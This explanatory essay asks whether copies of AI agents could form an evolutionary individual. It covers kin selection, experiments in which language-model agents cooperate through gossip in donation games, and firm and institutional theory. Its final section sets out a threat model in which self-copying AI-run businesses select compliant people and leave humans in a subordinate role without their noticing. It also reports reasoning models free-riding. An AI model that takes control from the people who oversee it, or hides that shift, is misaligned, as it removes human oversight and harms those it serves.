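Identical copies of an AI agent seem like ideal candidates for a transition because the cells in an animal's body are also clones. Evans and colleagues note that agents can now start copies of themselves, give them different subtasks and combine the results. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find a fault in some software. The agent starts ten copies, each of which searches a different part of the code. One finds the fault, the agent reports it, and the system shuts all ten copies down. Much like skin cells, the copies divide the work, do not compete, and end when they are no longer useful.

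Hamilton's rule explains the skin cell's sacrifice because the sacrifice helps the body reproduce, and the body's offspring carry the same genes. Shutting down the ten copies doesn't reduce the number of future copies, since the model's weights remain stored on the company's computers, so the cost in Hamilton's rule is zero. Finding the fault does not directly produce more copies either, so the benefit is also zero. The rule therefore does not predict that selection will favor the copies' behavior, even if relatedness is at its maximum of 1.

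Relatedness also loses its meaning when everyone is identical, because it compares individuals with the rest of the population. If every agent runs the same model, no agent is more likely than any other to share a given agent's weights, and selection has no differences to act on. If two models were competing, relatedness could matter, but only if agents that helped copies of their own model made that model more common.

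Developers currently decide which models to copy, and they respond mainly to test results and customers. In *The Resource Frame*, on the site AI Prospects, Eric Drexler writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. If the company replaces the programmer's model next month, it will probably do so because the new one finds more faults or is cheaper to run. A model whose copies helped each other could lose to one whose copies worked separately but faster.

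If customers want teamwork from AI agents, developers will select for it, just as shepherds bred dogs that worked well together. This would be breeding for cooperation, but it would not make a programmer's team of agents an evolutionary individual, because the team disbands when the job is done and leaves no daughter team.

Shared weights also do not guarantee shared aims. Two copies of one model can negotiate for a buyer and a seller, each trying to get the better price. Researchers have begun to study how models deal with their own copies. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), for example, uses a repeated public goods game to examine self-recognition. A model that gave more to its copies would be acting as relatives do, but kin selection would explain this only if such giving had led to more copies of the model.

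### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have learned more about cooperation among AI agents from game theory than from the theory of transitions. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play the donation game and told each one to maximize its own long-term reward. They paired the agents at random, swapped donor and recipient roles after each round, and never paired the same two agents twice, so no agent could directly repay a favor.

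Game theory predicts that self-interested players will never help if everyone knows when the game will end, or if only the two players involved see what the donor does. If the game has no fixed end and recipients tell everyone how donors behaved, cooperation can last, provided players care enough about later rounds, much as it can among people with reputations. But everyone refusing to help is also stable, so we can't predict from theory alone what the agents will do.

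The table shows how often agents helped when they could not gossip, in the game with no fixed end. It covers four chat models, which reply without reasoning at length first.

| Model | Share of opportunities in which agents helped |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% |

Within each row, all the agents ran on one model, so the two zeros come from groups of copies with identical weights that never helped each other. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make AI agents cooperate.

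Zhu and colleagues then let recipients broadcast messages about donors in one of five tones. Messages in the more negative tones warned donors that others might shun them. Agents could consult these messages and their own experience before deciding whether to help. Across eight models and three types of test, including a simulated market, gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and they could filter out false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. Simple good-or-bad ratings could not fully replace the messages.

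Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models did. They withheld help when it would bring nothing in return, and helped when a good reputation made it worthwhile. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had reported that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games, and Zhu and colleagues think their own result qualifies this. In their view, reasoning makes a model more sensitive to whether the rules reward selfishness, rather than selfish in general.

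The experiments have several limits. The models in the table are much weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026. The agents were self-interested because the researchers told them to be. Language models have also learned from many texts about game theory, so they may have been applying textbook strategies. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) addresses this last problem by examining whether agents without a trained language model's abilities can discover reputation-based cooperation through learning alone.

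### Incentives, firms and institutions

The theory of incentives predicts these results better than the theory of transitions, which makes no clear prediction because the agents left no descendants and their groups did not reproduce. Incentive theory identifies the conditions under which cooperation can last, and the reasoning models largely behaved as it predicts. But GPT-4o Mini helped in 36 percent of cases where a self-interested player never would, so a model's training can sometimes matter more than its incentives.

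Incentives also explain little about the programmer's ten copies, which have no separate rewards to pursue. Their success depends on how well the agent divides the work and checks the results, which are familiar management problems. Economists explain the size of firms by comparing the cost of doing a job inside the firm with the cost of buying it from outside. Millidge's internalization gap and Hanson's reply to Shulman are both versions of that comparison. The comparison suggests that the agent will use more copies of itself when they are cheap to instruct, and another company's specialist when the specialist is enough better to justify the price.

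Research on institutions becomes useful when agents work for people with different interests. Evans and colleagues suggest giving AI agents defined roles, like those of judges and attorneys in a courtroom, and using some AI systems to audit others. For example, a labor department's AI might check whether a company's hiring software discriminates. Someone would have to oversee the auditors, as with human officials. These arrangements don't require the AI agents and their auditors to become one individual.

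### What gets copied

Defenders of the transition frame can reply that these theories take the agents and their goals as given. An economist may be able to predict how an agent will respond to gossip, but not which agents will exist after many rounds of copying and selection. That prediction requires knowing what gets copied, who decides, and whether copies inherit the differences between agents.

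Rainey's best example is the business. Like human societies in Nejad Kourki's account, companies do not ordinarily reproduce, though they vary and compete. AI could let them reproduce. If a portable AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and run a company much like the original. A business copied once a month would go through 120 generations in ten years.

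The process would probably begin as breeding, with owners deciding which businesses to copy. Competition could then favor businesses that reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects these businesses to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

People might not stay in charge of such a partnership. When complex cells formed, one of the merging microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created the AI. He also thinks people could easily miss the change, because the AI would still look like one of their tools.
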